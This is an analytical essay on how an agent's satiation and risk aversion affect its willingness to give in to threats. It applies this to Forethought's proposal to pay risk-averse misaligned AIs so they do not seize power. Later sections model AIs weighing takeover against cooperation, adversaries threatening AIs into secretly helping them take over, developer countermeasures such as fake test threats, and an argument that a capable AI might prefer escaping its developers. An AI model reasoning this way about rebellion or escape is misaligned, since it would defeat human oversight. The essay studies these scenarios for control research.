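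Developers could not easily extend the experiment to such outcomes, because an honest gamble would have to include a real chance of one. Redwood Research recognises a similar difficulty with an AI that wants its weights stored permanently. The developers will either store them or not, so they can't honestly vary what they offer between trials, and they would have to rely on hypothetical questions or the AI's self-reports.

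The inequality about rival offers also leaves out punishment. Suppose the AI expects the rivals, if they win, to impose a harm K on any AI that refused to help them. That adds K × (1 − p) to the right-hand side. With both payments worth 1 and a 95% chance that humans stay in control (p = 0.95), the AI would still side with the rivals if K were above 18.

In Shulman's comparison, aggression is less attractive when a failed attack would lead to a terrible outcome. An AI with a lot to lose is safer in that respect, but easier to threaten for the same reason.

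### Weighing goods and bads

How exposed a contented agent is to such threats depends partly on how it combines good things with bad ones. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) distinguish two ways a moral view can do this when there is a limit to how much value it can assign. They ask how hard it would be to reach a very good future, so applying their distinction to how readily an individual agent gives in to threats is an inference.

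A view that weighs goods and bads jointly subtracts the bads (b) from the goods (g) and then applies a function v that levels off, giving a total value of v(g − b). A view that weighs them separately applies v to each and adds the results, giving v(g) + v(−b).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an outcome with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to an outcome with 5 units of goods and no bads. Suppose x units of goods are worth v(x) = x/(1 + x) and x units of bads are worth −v(x). The outcome without bads is then worth 0.83 on both views. On the joint view, the mixed outcome is worth v(9), or 0.90, so it is better. On the separate view, it is worth 0.91 for the goods minus 0.50 for the bad, or 0.41, so it is worse. Once there are plenty of goods, more of them add almost nothing on the separate view, but the first few bads still subtract a lot.

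Suppose an agent with the same utility function has 1,000 units of goods, which puts it at 99.9% of its maximum utility. A threatener demands 10 of them and threatens to create either 100 or 10,000 units of bads. The table gives the agent's concession threshold in each case.

| How the agent weighs goods and bads | Threat of 100 bads | Threat of 10,000 bads |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly, with a lower limit | 1 in 11 | 1 in 200,000 |
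| Separately, with a lower limit | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Separately, with no lower limit | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

The agent that weighs goods and bads jointly is hard to extort with a threat to create 100 bads, because it treats them as a loss of 100 goods and it has 900 more. Its surplus protects it against harms as well as losses, but only while the goods comfortably outnumber the bads. Against a threat of 10,000 bads, it concedes even more readily than the agent that weighs them separately with the same lower limit, because the bads would also cancel the goods it has.

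If there is no lower limit on value, the threatener can keep lowering the threshold by threatening something worse. *No Easy Eutopia* describes two imaginary views on which a pleasant future limited to the solar system is worth 0.8, where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The view with a lower limit rates the worst feasible future at −1, while the view without one rates it at −10,000. Suppose an agent in the pleasant future can avert the worst one by giving up something worth 0.01. Its threshold is about 1 in 180 with the lower limit and about 1 in a million without it. The view without the limit weighs goods and bads jointly, so joint weighing can't make up for the lack of a lower limit when the threat is severe enough.

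Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, of the views with an upper limit, separate weighing with no meaningful lower limit is perhaps the least implausible. Under joint weighing, a tiny shift in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. If separate weighing has a lower limit, a few goods would outweigh an enormous amount of further suffering in a world already close to that limit.

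If they are right, an agent that held the most defensible view of this kind would be easy to satisfy and very easy to threaten. *Convergence and Compromise* reaches the related conclusion that, on such views, the future could lose most of its value if people devoted even a small fraction of resources to carrying out threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that they haven't studied threats closely and that there is little public writing on the subject.

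### A floor under utility

If the problem is that an agent's utility has no lower limit, one solution is to add one. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in *Change utility, reduce extortion* for a friendly AI, meaning one that wants what is good for people. He supposed that the right utility function for this AI had no limit in either direction, so an extorting AI could threaten it with unlimited harm.

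Armstrong first finds a level of utility so low that the world would essentially never fall below it by accident, incompetence or indifference. Only an AI deliberately making things worse would take it there. He then has the friendly AI value every outcome below this floor as if it were exactly at the floor, so an extorter gains no further leverage by threatening those outcomes. The friendly AI's everyday behaviour should hardly change, because such outcomes almost never arise without a threat.

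A completely flat floor leaves the AI indifferent between terrible outcomes and even worse ones. Armstrong therefore describes a second version that still ranks outcomes below the floor correctly but makes the floor the level an extorter would aim for. He presents both versions as crude hacks that would reduce the damage from extortion without ending it.

The floor does make the AI less willing to give in to extreme threats. Let c be the utility it loses by giving in and L the distance from its present utility down to the floor. No threat can lower its utility by more than L, so it never gives in when the risk of the threat being carried out is below c/L. Suppose c is 1 unit and L is 1,000 units. Without the floor, a threat to lower the AI's utility by a million units would work at any risk above one in a million, but with the floor it works only above one in a thousand. An extorter therefore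 can't always make up for low credibility by threatening something worse, as it could if there were no floor.

That minimum will usually be low. The floor has to lie below anything that could happen naturally, so L is large, and the AI still pays when c is small and the threat is reasonably believable. For a satiable agent paying out of its surplus, c is zero, so c/L is also zero and the floor doesn't make the agent any less willing to pay.

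A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a different problem. If utility has no upper limit, an extorter could threaten to cap it, and losing unlimited rewards could be as bad as suffering unlimited punishment. The extorter could also let the AI's utility grow to an enormous level and then threaten to take it all away. The commenter suggested adding an upper limit as well. The reply was that people would like the unlimited rewards, and that a cap would almost guarantee they never got them.

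A satiable agent's utility already has the upper limit. An extorter gains little by letting the agent prosper before making the threat, because the agent's utility soon stops rising. If that utility also has a lower limit, no threat can reduce it by more than the distance between the two. So Armstrong's proposal suits satiable agents better than the unlimited agent he had in mind, as long as the demand is for something they would miss.

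Another commenter thought the AI shouldn't change its values. It could instead avoid growing large enough to be worth threatening until it was sure the extorter couldn't harm it. This would be a sacrifice for an agent with unlimited wants, but a satiable one could stop at its satiation point and lose nothing.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes another change of values, which is meant to reduce the harm a threat does rather than the resources it extracts. The agent would come to care intensely about preventing something meaningless, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, so that threateners would threaten to make one instead of threatening the agent's life. Baumann wants the agent to respond to threats just as it did before, so it might still hand over resources, but a threatener who carried out the threat would only produce a harmless metal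 ball.

### When the four claims hold

The claim about surplus holds for threats to destroy resources, as long as the surplus is bigger than the threatened loss. It doesn't apply to injuries or other harms that the agent's resources can't make up for. Even where the claim holds, the agent has no reason to refuse a demand that is also smaller than its surplus.

The claim about cheap repairs holds in more cases, because people can also undo some harms that aren't losses of resources, for example by restoring a deleted model from a copy. The claim depends on a guarantor whom the agent trusts and who will pay for damage without refunding the agent's payments to threateners. The guarantor can also hold the reserve that would make the agent worth robbing if the agent held it. The threatener may then threaten the guarantor instead, whose wants may not be modest.

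The claim about wealth is the weakest. It applies only to an agent that keeps no reserve and has no control over anything a threatener wants, including other people's property. Even then, having little to take affects how many threats the agent receives but gives it no reason to refuse one.

The claim about an adversary's offers holds for bribes if the agent trusts the payments it already receives. It extends to threats only if complying would leave the agent at least as badly off as anything the adversary could do to it. Developers might come close to this with an AI that cared only about its score on the present task, if they alone set the score and took it away whenever the AI helped an adversary. Redwood Research counts preferences about distant places or the far future as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over what happens there. For the same reason, developers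 would struggle to protect an AI with such preferences from threats.

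## How the answer depends on surplus, demand and harm

Both arguments follow from the formula for the concession threshold. Which one applies to an agent depends on how its surplus compares with what the threatener demands and what the threatener can destroy.

### Three cases from one formula

Take the simplest kind of satiable agent, which values every unit equally up to its satiation point, s. Its utility when it holds w is

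u(w) = min(w, s),

the smaller of the two numbers. It can lose its whole surplus, m = w − s, without losing any utility, and after that each further unit costs it one unit of utility.

When the harm is larger than the demand, there are three possibilities:

- The harm fits within the surplus (h ≤ m). The agent loses nothing whether it pays or refuses, so the threat has no force.
- The demand fits within the surplus but the harm doesn't (d ≤ m < h). Paying costs nothing and the punishment would hurt, so the threshold is 0 and the agent pays at any risk above zero.
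- Both exceed the surplus (m < d < h). The threshold is (d − m)/(h − m). This is always below d/h, because taking m away from both numbers shrinks the smaller one by a larger proportion.

Suppose the agent needs 100 units and holds 150. It ignores a threat to destroy 40, because it would still have 110. If someone demands 30 and threatens to destroy 120, it always gives in, since that leaves it with 120 and the punishment would leave it with 30. If the demand rises to 60 and the threat stays the same, giving in leaves it 10 units short and the punishment would leave it 70 short. It then gives in only if the chance of punishment is above 10/70, or 0.14. For an agent that valued all 150 units equally, this threshold would be 0.5.

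If the demand stays at 10 and the harm at 100, the agent's threshold is 0.10 with no surplus, 0.053 with a surplus of 5, and 0 with a surplus from 10 up to just under 100. Extra wealth therefore makes the agent easier to extort until its surplus reaches 100, when this threat stops working. People who think satiable agents give in easily and people who think they have little to fear may be picturing the same agent at different levels of wealth.

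Without a surplus, this agent is no easier to extort than one that values every unit equally. The quadratic agent at its satiation point had a threshold of 0.01 against the same threat, because the last few units before that point were worth almost nothing to it. An agent close to satiation therefore gives in readily only if its utility flattens out as it approaches that point or it holds a surplus.

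The model also gives the largest payment the agent will make. If the harm exceeds the surplus and the agent thinks the threatener will carry out the threat with probability p, it will pay up to

m + p(h − m).

At a 1% risk of losing 120 units, the agent with 150 units will hand over 50.7, while an agent that valued every unit equally would hand over 1.2. Nearly all of the 50.7 is surplus, which the agent gives up however small the risk, so it would still hand over 50 at a risk of one in a million.

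### Utility that levels off gradually

The earlier example of utility that approaches a limit without reaching it was 1 − e^(−x/k). Economists call this a constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility function and usually write it as 1 − e^(−αw), where a larger α makes the curve flatten sooner.

A CARA agent that pays d loses e^(−αw) × (e^(αd) − 1) units of utility. If the threatener punishes it, it loses e^(−αw) × (e^(αh) − 1). Wealth appears only in the first factor, which cancels:

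p* = (e^(αd) − 1) / (e^(αh) − 1).

If the demand is 10, the harm is 100 and α is 0.01, the threshold is 0.061. Forethought uses this value of α as its running example in proposing that developers train AIs to be risk-averse. An agent with 200 units has about 86% of its maximum possible utility, and it would lose 0.014 by paying and 0.23 if punished. With 1,000 units, it has more than 99.99% of the maximum, and it would lose about 0.000005 by paying and about 0.00008 if punished. Both losses are about 3,000 times smaller than before, so the threshold is the same. The richer agent loses almost nothing by giving in, but it gives in no more readily than the poorer one.

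Forethought notes that CARA is the only kind of risk aversion with this property. The agent's choices also don't depend on unrelated risks, so an independent threat from somebody else wouldn't change its answer to this one. The threshold does depend on α. It is 0.096 when α is 0.001, which is close to the threshold for an agent that values every unit equally, and about 1 in 13,000 when α is 0.1.

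Logarithmic utility, ln w, has no upper limit, and the threshold rises with wealth. It is 0.074 when the agent holds 200 units and 0.098 when it holds 2,000. One might guess that this is because the agent is insatiable, but some agents with an upper limit behave the same way. If utility is −1/w, it levels off towards zero, and the threshold is

p* = (d/h) × (w − h)/(w − d).

This rises from 0.053 at 200 units to 0.095 at 2,000. The agent gets closer to its maximum utility and becomes harder to extort.

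The table compares these agents with the ones that have an exact satiation point. The demand is 10 and the harm is 100 throughout.

| Utility | Upper limit | p* at w = 200 | p* at w = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit valued equally | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic, ln w | None | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| −1/w | Approached, never reached | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | Approached, never reached | 0.061 | 0.061 |
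| Quadratic | Reached at 2,000 | 0.098 | 0.01 |
| min(w, s) | Reached at 1,950 | 0.10 | 0 |

A theorem by the statistician John Pratt, set out in HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, explains why the smooth curves differ. Pratt used a measure called absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), which is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra unit falls as wealth rises. He proved that an agent with higher absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth will pay more to avoid any given gamble. Refusing a threat is a gamble and paying avoids it, so that agent also has a lower concession threshold. The same comparison works for one agent at two levels of wealth.

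Absolute risk aversion at wealth w is 1/w for logarithmic utility and 2/w for the utility function −1/w, so as these agents grow richer, it falls and their thresholds rise. For a CARA agent it is α at every wealth level. For the quadratic agent it is 1 divided by the gap between the agent's wealth and its satiation point, so it grows without limit as the agent approaches satiation.

According to the HET Website, the economists John Hicks and Kenneth Arrow criticized quadratic utility in the 1960s because it implies that richer people are less willing to take a given risk. Arrow expected the reverse, since otherwise people would put less money into risky investments as they grew richer. This is a good objection to quadratic utility as a description of investors, but it doesn't show how an agent close to satiation would behave. If the value of an extra unit falls smoothly to zero at some level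 of wealth, absolute risk aversion must grow without limit as wealth approaches that level, whatever the exact curve. So if Arrow is right about investors, it is probably because few of them are close to having all the money they could use.

The table also assumes that the threatener can destroy only 100 units. If it could destroy everything the agent owns and still demanded 10, the CARA agent's threshold would fall from 0.061 when it owns 100 units to 0.016 at 200 and about 1 in 209,000 at 1,000. Part of this fall is unrelated to satiation. Ten units is a smaller share of a bigger loss, so the threshold of an agent that values every unit equally would also fall, from 0.10 to 0.05 and then 0.01. The rest comes from the limit on the CARA agent's utility. When it owns 1,000 units, the last 10 add almost nothing, but losing everything would take it from nearly its maximum utility to none.

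So the effect of wealth depends on whether the harm is a fixed amount or a share of what the agent has. A burglar can take only what fits in a van, while someone with the password to a bank account can empty it. As a CARA agent grows richer, it gives in to the burglar just as readily as before, but it gives in far more readily to the password thief.

### One desire without a limit

Few agents want only one thing. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a single unlimited desire makes the whole agent insatiable. People want enough oxygen and then stop thinking about it, but many would go on improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it, so someone with both desires would still have a use for more resources after getting enough oxygen.

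A limited desire can have the same effect if the agent is never certain it has achieved its aim. In the site's example, an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep using resources to become more certain that the car was red and to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

Knowing that a powerful AI prefers more to less is enough to answer the site's question of whether it would leave people any resources. But how readily an agent gives in to a threat depends on how strong its unlimited desire is compared with everything else it could lose.

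The agent that needs 100 units and holds 150 ignores a threat to destroy 40 of them. The threat would work if the agent also had a weak extra desire, so that every unit it held, needed or not, added another 0.01 to its utility. If the threatener demanded 4 units, the agent would lose 0.04 by handing them over and 0.4 if punished, so its threshold would be 0.1, the same as for an agent that values every unit equally. Making the extra desire a thousand times weaker wouldn't change this, because both losses come entirely from that desire.

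The result is very different when the demand is for 30 units and the threatened harm is 120. Giving in lowers the agent's utility by 0.3 and the punishment would lower it by 71.2, so the probability of punishment at which it gives in rises only from 0 to about 1 in 240. A weak unlimited desire removes the immunity that a surplus gives, but the agent still hands over the surplus when there is even a small risk of serious harm. Mixed preferences therefore weaken the view that satiable agents have little to fear more than they weaken the view that these agents give in easily.

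The immunity is easy to restore, though. Destroying 40 units would harm this agent by only 0.4, so if it disliked giving in to threats by 0.5, it would refuse even when certain of punishment. The same dislike would raise its threshold against the threat to destroy 120 units to only about 1 in 90.

A stronger unlimited desire does make an agent harder to extort. Add εw to the quadratic utility, so that each unit is worth an extra ε however many the agent has. At the old satiation point the threshold becomes

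p* = d(d + ε) / [h(h + ε)].

With a demand of 10, a harm of 100 and ε = 100, the threshold is 1,100/20,000, or 0.055, up from 0.01. This agent behaves like a purely quadratic agent that is 50 units short of satiation. With ε = 1, the threshold is only 0.011, although that agent's wants are also unlimited.

Satisfied desires still affect how an agent responds to a threat, because the threat can leave them unsatisfied. A diver with plenty of air doesn't need another tank, but would give up a great deal to someone who threatened to shut off the air.

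Uncertainty about how much is enough also moves the threshold towards that of an agent that values every unit equally. Suppose the agent with 150 units thinks it equally likely that it needs 100 or all 150. Giving up 30 would leave it no worse off in the first case and 30 units worse off in the second, an average loss of 15. Losing 120 would leave it 70 or 120 units worse off, an average loss of 95. Its threshold is therefore 15/95, or about 0.16, compared with 0 if it were sure it needed 100 and 0.25 if it were sure it needed 150. It also can't ignore a threat to destroy 40 units, as it could if it were sure it needed only 100, because there is an even chance that it needs them.

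A related page on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, describes the argument about adding up preferences as a simplification. Its deeper claim is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing it a little but not too much, so modest wants wouldn't survive as an AI became superintelligent. The site bases this prediction about how AIs develop on what it describes as a pattern in past research. If the prediction is right, very capable AIs with purely satiable preferences will be rare, and the thresholds for mixed preferences will be the more useful guide.

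### How much harm to threaten

A threatener who can overcome a target's surplus by threatening a bigger harm still has to decide how big to make it. Baumann raises this question in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* and leaves it open. A bigger threat gives the target more reason to give in, but carrying it out is also worse for the threatener. He expects threateners wouldn't always choose the biggest threat available, and he says a formal account would be valuable.

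The surplus model supplies part of an answer. Suppose Bob has $25,000 and needs $10,000, and Alice can destroy as much of his money as she likes at a cost to herself of five cents per dollar, the same rate as her original button. Bob can ignore a threat to destroy $12,000, which would cost Alice $600 to carry out, because he would still have $13,000. A threat to destroy $16,000 would cost her $800 to carry out, but Bob will pay up to $15,000 to avoid even a small risk of it.

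The notes *credible commitments*, hosted by the University of California, San Diego, point out that Alice takes that loss only if the threat fails. The bigger threat works, so she loses less by making it than by making the smaller one.

A larger surplus doesn't help Bob here. If it were $150,000, Alice would have to threaten about ten times as much damage, but she could also demand ten times as much money, so her possible gain would still be about 20 times her possible loss.

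Bob's surplus starts to protect him if the cost of doing damage rises faster than the damage. Suppose destroying $10,000 still costs Alice $500, but each doubling of the damage quadruples the cost. If Bob has a surplus of $15,000, he is still worth threatening, since Alice can gain about 12 times what carrying out the threat would cost her. If he has a surplus of $200,000, any threat big enough to hurt him would cost her more to carry out than the $200,000 she hopes to take.

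Even then, the cost protects Bob only if it stops her from trying or makes him certain that she is bluffing. His threshold is zero for a demand within his surplus, so if he cares only about money, doubting her isn't enough to make him refuse.

Alice has a further reason to make big threats if Bob's utility curves like a CARA agent's. With α at 0.01, such an agent will pay up to 1.7 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100, which is 70% more than the average loss of 1. It will pay up to 540 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which is 54 times the average loss of 10. Alice can therefore get over 300 times as much from this agent by threatening ten times the harm. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) introduced the term "size-of-risk aversion" for this pattern, in which people pay a greater percentage above the average loss to insure against bigger risks.

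The threatener may also be able to destroy only resources. The worst it can do then is leave the agent with nothing, which lowers the utility of an agent with utility min(w, s) by exactly s units. That agent will therefore pay at most m + p × s. Modest needs keep the second term small but don't protect the surplus, m.

An agent can lower the limit by spreading out what it owns. If the agent that needs 100 units splits its 150 equally among three places, someone who can destroy only one of them can't hurt it. If it uses two places, losing one would leave it 25 units short, so it will hand over its whole surplus of 50 to avoid the risk.

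A threatener could first destroy one of an agent's three stores, so that losing a second would hurt the agent. This might also make the next threat more believable, since Baumann mentions in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that carrying out part of a threat can show commitment. But it would destroy the 50 units that the agent would have given up most easily. With no surplus left, the agent would give up only 5 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing another 50.

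## When an employer's incentives compete with a threat

So far, each target has faced one threatener and answered to nobody else. An AI that works for a company also has an employer, who can pay it or stop paying it. If an adversary threatens such an AI, whether it gives in to the adversary or the employer matters more than how readily it gives in.

The fullest discussion of this concerns *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal that the philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote with MacAskill for Forethought in June 2026.

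### Ten cents a day

The proposal is for misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their developers didn't intend. If the developers would modify or shut down such an AI as soon as it acted on its goals, it has little to lose by trying to seize power first. Paying it for its work would give it something to lose. But an AI that valued every unit of resources equally, and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only in return for more than half the universe, and it probably wouldn't believe an offer that large.

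Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to be risk-averse in their own resources, ideally with CARA utility. Since that utility never exceeds 1, a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth at most 0.5. Suppose α is 0.01, with wealth in dollars, and a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing. Suppose also that the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if

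0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about 393.2, so the AI prefers a 51% chance of a promised $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

The necessary payment falls quickly as the AI becomes more confident that it will be paid. No payment is enough if its confidence is 50% or below. The payment is $622 at 50.1% confidence, about $179 at 60%, and $81 at 90%.

The $394 is the present value of all the AI's future pay. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day, roughly a thousandth of what leading developers charged for their best models in 2026. Forethought recommends paying much more, partly in case developers misjudge how risk-averse or trusting an AI is, and partly because AIs may deserve it. It also recommends paying every running copy, since a copy may not care what the others receive.

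Too much risk aversion, however, could make small, safe thefts attractive. If α were 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. Setting α too low would only raise the payment needed for cooperation. At one in a million, that payment is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks would still be worth paying for the work of a very capable AI.

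### Credible offers and large ones

An adversary could try to hire the AI too. But if the AI thinks the adversary has at most a 50% chance of keeping its word, no promise from the adversary can have an expected utility above 0.5, so the AI still prefers the developers' offer of a 51% chance of $394. Forethought sees this as the great advantage of risk-averse AIs, which care more about whether an offer is credible than about how big it is. Thornley estimates that size stops mattering at about $500, where utility is already 0.993.

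The ceiling limits how much utility the AI can gain, but an AI with $500 still has 0.993 to lose. Thornley acknowledges one effect of this when discussing paying AIs for AI safety research. If developers promised $500 for doing the work and a later bonus for doing it well, the AI wouldn't propose any plan that put the $500 at more than a 0.7% risk, however good the plan was. He suggests that developers make clear that they will pay the $500 almost regardless of what the AI proposes.

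An AI that gives up a large bonus to avoid a 0.7% risk to its pay sounds easy to threaten.

### An offer with a threat attached

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about decision theory and AI, raised this objection in the comments on the proposal. He imagined a foreign adversary messaging the AI with instructions to secretly help it take over the world. If the adversary judges that the AI isn't trying as hard as it can, it will strike the AI's data centers and leave the AI with nothing. If the adversary wins, it will protect the AI and keep it supplied forever. An agent that cares mostly about avoiding the worst outcome would seem to have every reason to obey.

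Thornley replied that the developers can make the same threat more effectively. They can take away the AI's pay if it helps the adversary, which leaves it with nothing. They can also watch it closely, make public commitments, and build a record of keeping them. The adversary probably can't see what the AI does nearly as well, so it may spare an AI that refused or punish one that obeyed. Striking a data center is also more drastic than stopping a wage, and more likely to fail. And the threat may actually come from the developers, who can send AIs many fake threats to see how they respond.

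Suppose, for example, the AI thinks the adversary has a 2% chance of destroying everything the AI has if it refuses and a 0.5% chance if it obeys. It thinks the developers have a 1% chance of taking everything away if it refuses (by mistake) and a 30% chance if it obeys. If the two risks are independent, the AI has about a 3% chance of losing everything by refusing and about a 30% chance by obeying. It therefore refuses, although it would have obeyed if the adversary's threat had been the only one.

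The formula for the concession threshold assumed that an AI faces no further risk once it gives in. In this case it still does, and each side's influence depends on how much more risk it poses to an AI that refuses it than to one that obeys. An adversary certain to strike either way would therefore have no influence. Here the difference in risk is 1.5 percentage points for the adversary and 29 for the developers.

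This is a good reply for an AI that runs on its developers' computers under their supervision. It is weaker if the adversary has stolen a copy of the AI and runs it elsewhere, because the adversary can then watch that copy as closely as the developers watch theirs. An adversary could also exploit the developers' punishments by threatening to fake evidence that the AI had misbehaved. The more reliably the developers punish misbehavior, the more frightening this threat would be, unless the AI trusted them to detect the fake.

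### When the worst outcome has no floor

For an AI that values resources for their own sake, the worst outcome is having none. Forethought also considers an AI that wants resources only as a means. It cares about its "paperclip-score", the number of blue paperclips in the world minus the number of red ones. Each dollar lets it make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01 × score). Its utility has an upper limit but no lower one. With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, its utility is about minus 485 million.

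Such an AI is desperate to avoid catastrophe, but it also cares a great deal about making one slightly less bad. If it has made 394 blue paperclips, the same 2,000 red ones leave its utility at about minus 9.4 million, so a few hundred dollars' worth of blue paperclips cancels 98% of the loss. Forethought calls this mitigation and uses it to argue that these AIs wouldn't try to seize power just to prevent catastrophes.

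In its example, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would prevent. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over can cut the risk to 10% by rebelling. If it cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of getting its $394 and using it. That leaves a 9.8% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a mitigated one, which is about a fiftieth as bad. Together, these are as bad as a 9.998% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe, so the AI slightly prefers to cooperate.

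Wei Dai adapted his threat to this AI. The adversary now threatens to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth if the AI doesn't help. Nobody could then ever make another blue paperclip.

Thornley answered with a model in which the AI simply minimizes the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe. That outcome requires the adversary to carry out its threat and the mitigation to fail. The AI therefore gives in if

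P(executed | refuse) × P(mitigation fails | refuse) > P(executed | comply) × P(mitigation fails | comply).

Dividing both sides by P(executed | comply) and by P(mitigation fails | refuse) puts everything the adversary controls on the left and everything the developers control on the right:

P(executed | refuse) / P(executed | comply) > P(mitigation fails | comply) / P(mitigation fails | refuse).

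The left side is how many times more likely the adversary is to carry out the threat if the AI refuses. The right side is how many times more likely the mitigation is to fail if the AI complies, because the developers have stopped paying for it. The AI gives in when the left side is larger.

Suppose that, as before, the adversary has a 2% chance of carrying out its threat if the AI refuses and a 0.5% chance if it complies. The AI's mitigation fails 5% of the time if it refuses and 50% of the time if it complies. The developers' ratio of 10 is higher than the adversary's ratio of 4, so the AI refuses. The chance of an unmitigated catastrophe is 0.1% if it refuses and 0.25% if it complies.

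| Case | Adversary's ratio | Developers' ratio | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2% / 0.5% = 4 | 50% / 5% = 10 | Refuses |
| Adversary's risks both a thousand times smaller | 0.002% / 0.0005% = 4 | 50% / 5% = 10 | Refuses |
| Adversary more reliably spares an AI that complies | 2% / 0.1% = 20 | 50% / 5% = 10 | Gives in |
| The same, but developers mitigate more reliably after a refusal | 2% / 0.1% = 20 | 50% / 1% = 50 | Refuses |
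| Mitigation is impossible | 2% / 0.5% = 4 | 100% / 100% = 1 | Gives in |

The second row shows that the adversary gains nothing in this model by making its threat more believable overall. It has to make the danger depend more on what the AI does. The third row shows that it can do this by being kinder to AIs that comply.

In the model, a mitigated catastrophe counts as harmless, which is only roughly true. If the payment is small, the remaining harm matters too. In the original case, with a single payment that arrives 95% of the time if the AI refuses and 50% of the time if it complies, the AI refuses only if the payment is worth more than about $240. So the size of the developers' payment does matter under threat, although a few hundred dollars is enough here for the AI to refuse.

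### Harms that nobody can offset

Wei Dai replied that the developers' ratio in his example is about 1, as in the table's last row. Nobody can make up for a million red paperclips followed by the destruction of the Earth, so mitigation fails whatever the AI does. The adversary then needs only a ratio slightly above 1. The threat could succeed if the AI thinks that refusing carries a two-in-a-million risk and complying a one-in-a-million risk.

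This would be an extreme case of giving in readily. If the threat is 2,000 red paperclips, refusing only has to raise the risk by about one in 485 million to outweigh anything the AI could gain from its job. If the threat is a million, the necessary increase is too small to have any practical meaning.

Mitigation is possible if the AI can make enough blue paperclips in time and they survive, however many red ones there are. With this utility function, 394 blue paperclips cancel 98% of the loss whether there are 2,000 red ones or a million. Any blue paperclips the AI made before the threat arrived make the catastrophe less bad, but by the same amount whether it refuses or complies, so they don't affect its choice. The developers' ratio rises above 1 only if an AI that refuses gets something extra and can use it before the adversary acts.

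One of Thornley's answers could provide this. Developers could promise to pay an AI extra whenever it produces credible evidence that somebody is threatening it. They could also offset the damage from a threat only if the AI reports it. Either policy would make mitigation much less likely to fail after a refusal, and reporting would warn the developers about the adversary. Neither would do much against an adversary that could strike within minutes.

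His other answer is that developers could make smaller threats of their own. They might threaten to create a few red paperclips if they catch the AI working for an adversary. For this AI, 400 more red paperclips make any catastrophe about 55 times worse, however bad it already was. Suppose the developers threaten to create 400, and would do so 40% of the time if the AI complied with the adversary and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it refused. If the adversary's risk is 2% when the AI refuses and 0.5% when it complies, complying would be nearly four times as bad as refusing, even if no mitigation were possible.

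Developers could also keep sending the AI fake threats and create red paperclips in a tiny fraction of the cases where it gives in. Suppose 99% of threats are fake, and the developers create the paperclips after one in a thousand of the fake threats the AI gives in to. If the real adversary's risks are the same as before and the harm is equally large, giving in carries a risk of about 0.1%, compared with 0.02% for refusing.

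Wei Dai thought no developer would find it ethically acceptable to match the adversary's threat. Thornley was unsure whether developers would accept even his milder versions. He thought these were less bad because the harm would be small or very unlikely, and that the developers' other advantages might make them unnecessary. Red paperclips are harmless to everyone else, but if an AI cared about people's suffering instead, the adversary and the developers would both be threatening to hurt people.

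Forethought advises against creating an AI with CARA utility that cares only about human welfare, because it might refuse instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct, to avoid a tiny risk of a hellish future. Forethought instead favors AIs that care about following instructions within constraints. For such an AI, a catastrophe would be an outcome in which it disobeyed in some terrible way. An adversary would have trouble threatening the AI with that outcome, because obeying the adversary would bring it about.

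Developers might also be able to keep an AI's values secret, so that adversaries wouldn't know what to threaten. This conflicts with another use of the proposal, in which developers let misaligned AIs spend money freely to find out what the AIs want. The more people see the results, the harder the results will be to keep from an adversary.

Wei Dai also doubted that an AI with enemies could have CARA preferences over resources. If it expected a winner-take-all war, resources would be almost useless to it until it had nearly enough to win, and then extremely valuable. Thornley agreed that this would follow if resources could help the AI only by letting it win, but he thought that even a fairly small chance of using them to soften a defeat would make it risk-averse again.

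### Is the employer a threat too?

The developers' main protection against the adversary is that they can take away what the AI has. Wei Dai argued that this makes the arrangement less cooperative than it looks. Once the AI is fairly rich, another day's pay adds almost nothing to its utility, so the AI works mostly because the developers could ruin it and because they protect it from others.

The developers are then a danger to the AI for as long as it works for them, because they might ruin it through human error, a change in politics or the decay of their institutions. The AI faces that risk every year it stays, whereas it risks getting caught only once if it escapes. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore prefer to escape and look after itself, perhaps with help from other AIs. Wei Dai compared the arrangement to capturing an object that a scientist treasures, then making the scientist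 work for a nominal wage by threatening to destroy it.

Thornley replied that a risk-averse AI acts as if it cared only about the near future. However much it already has, it badly wants about another $400 and cares very little about anything beyond that. At $10 a day, it will have the next $400 in 40 days. If there is a 1% chance each year that the developers ruin it, the risk is 63% over a century but only about 0.1% over those 40 days, which is much lower than the risk of failing in most escape attempts.

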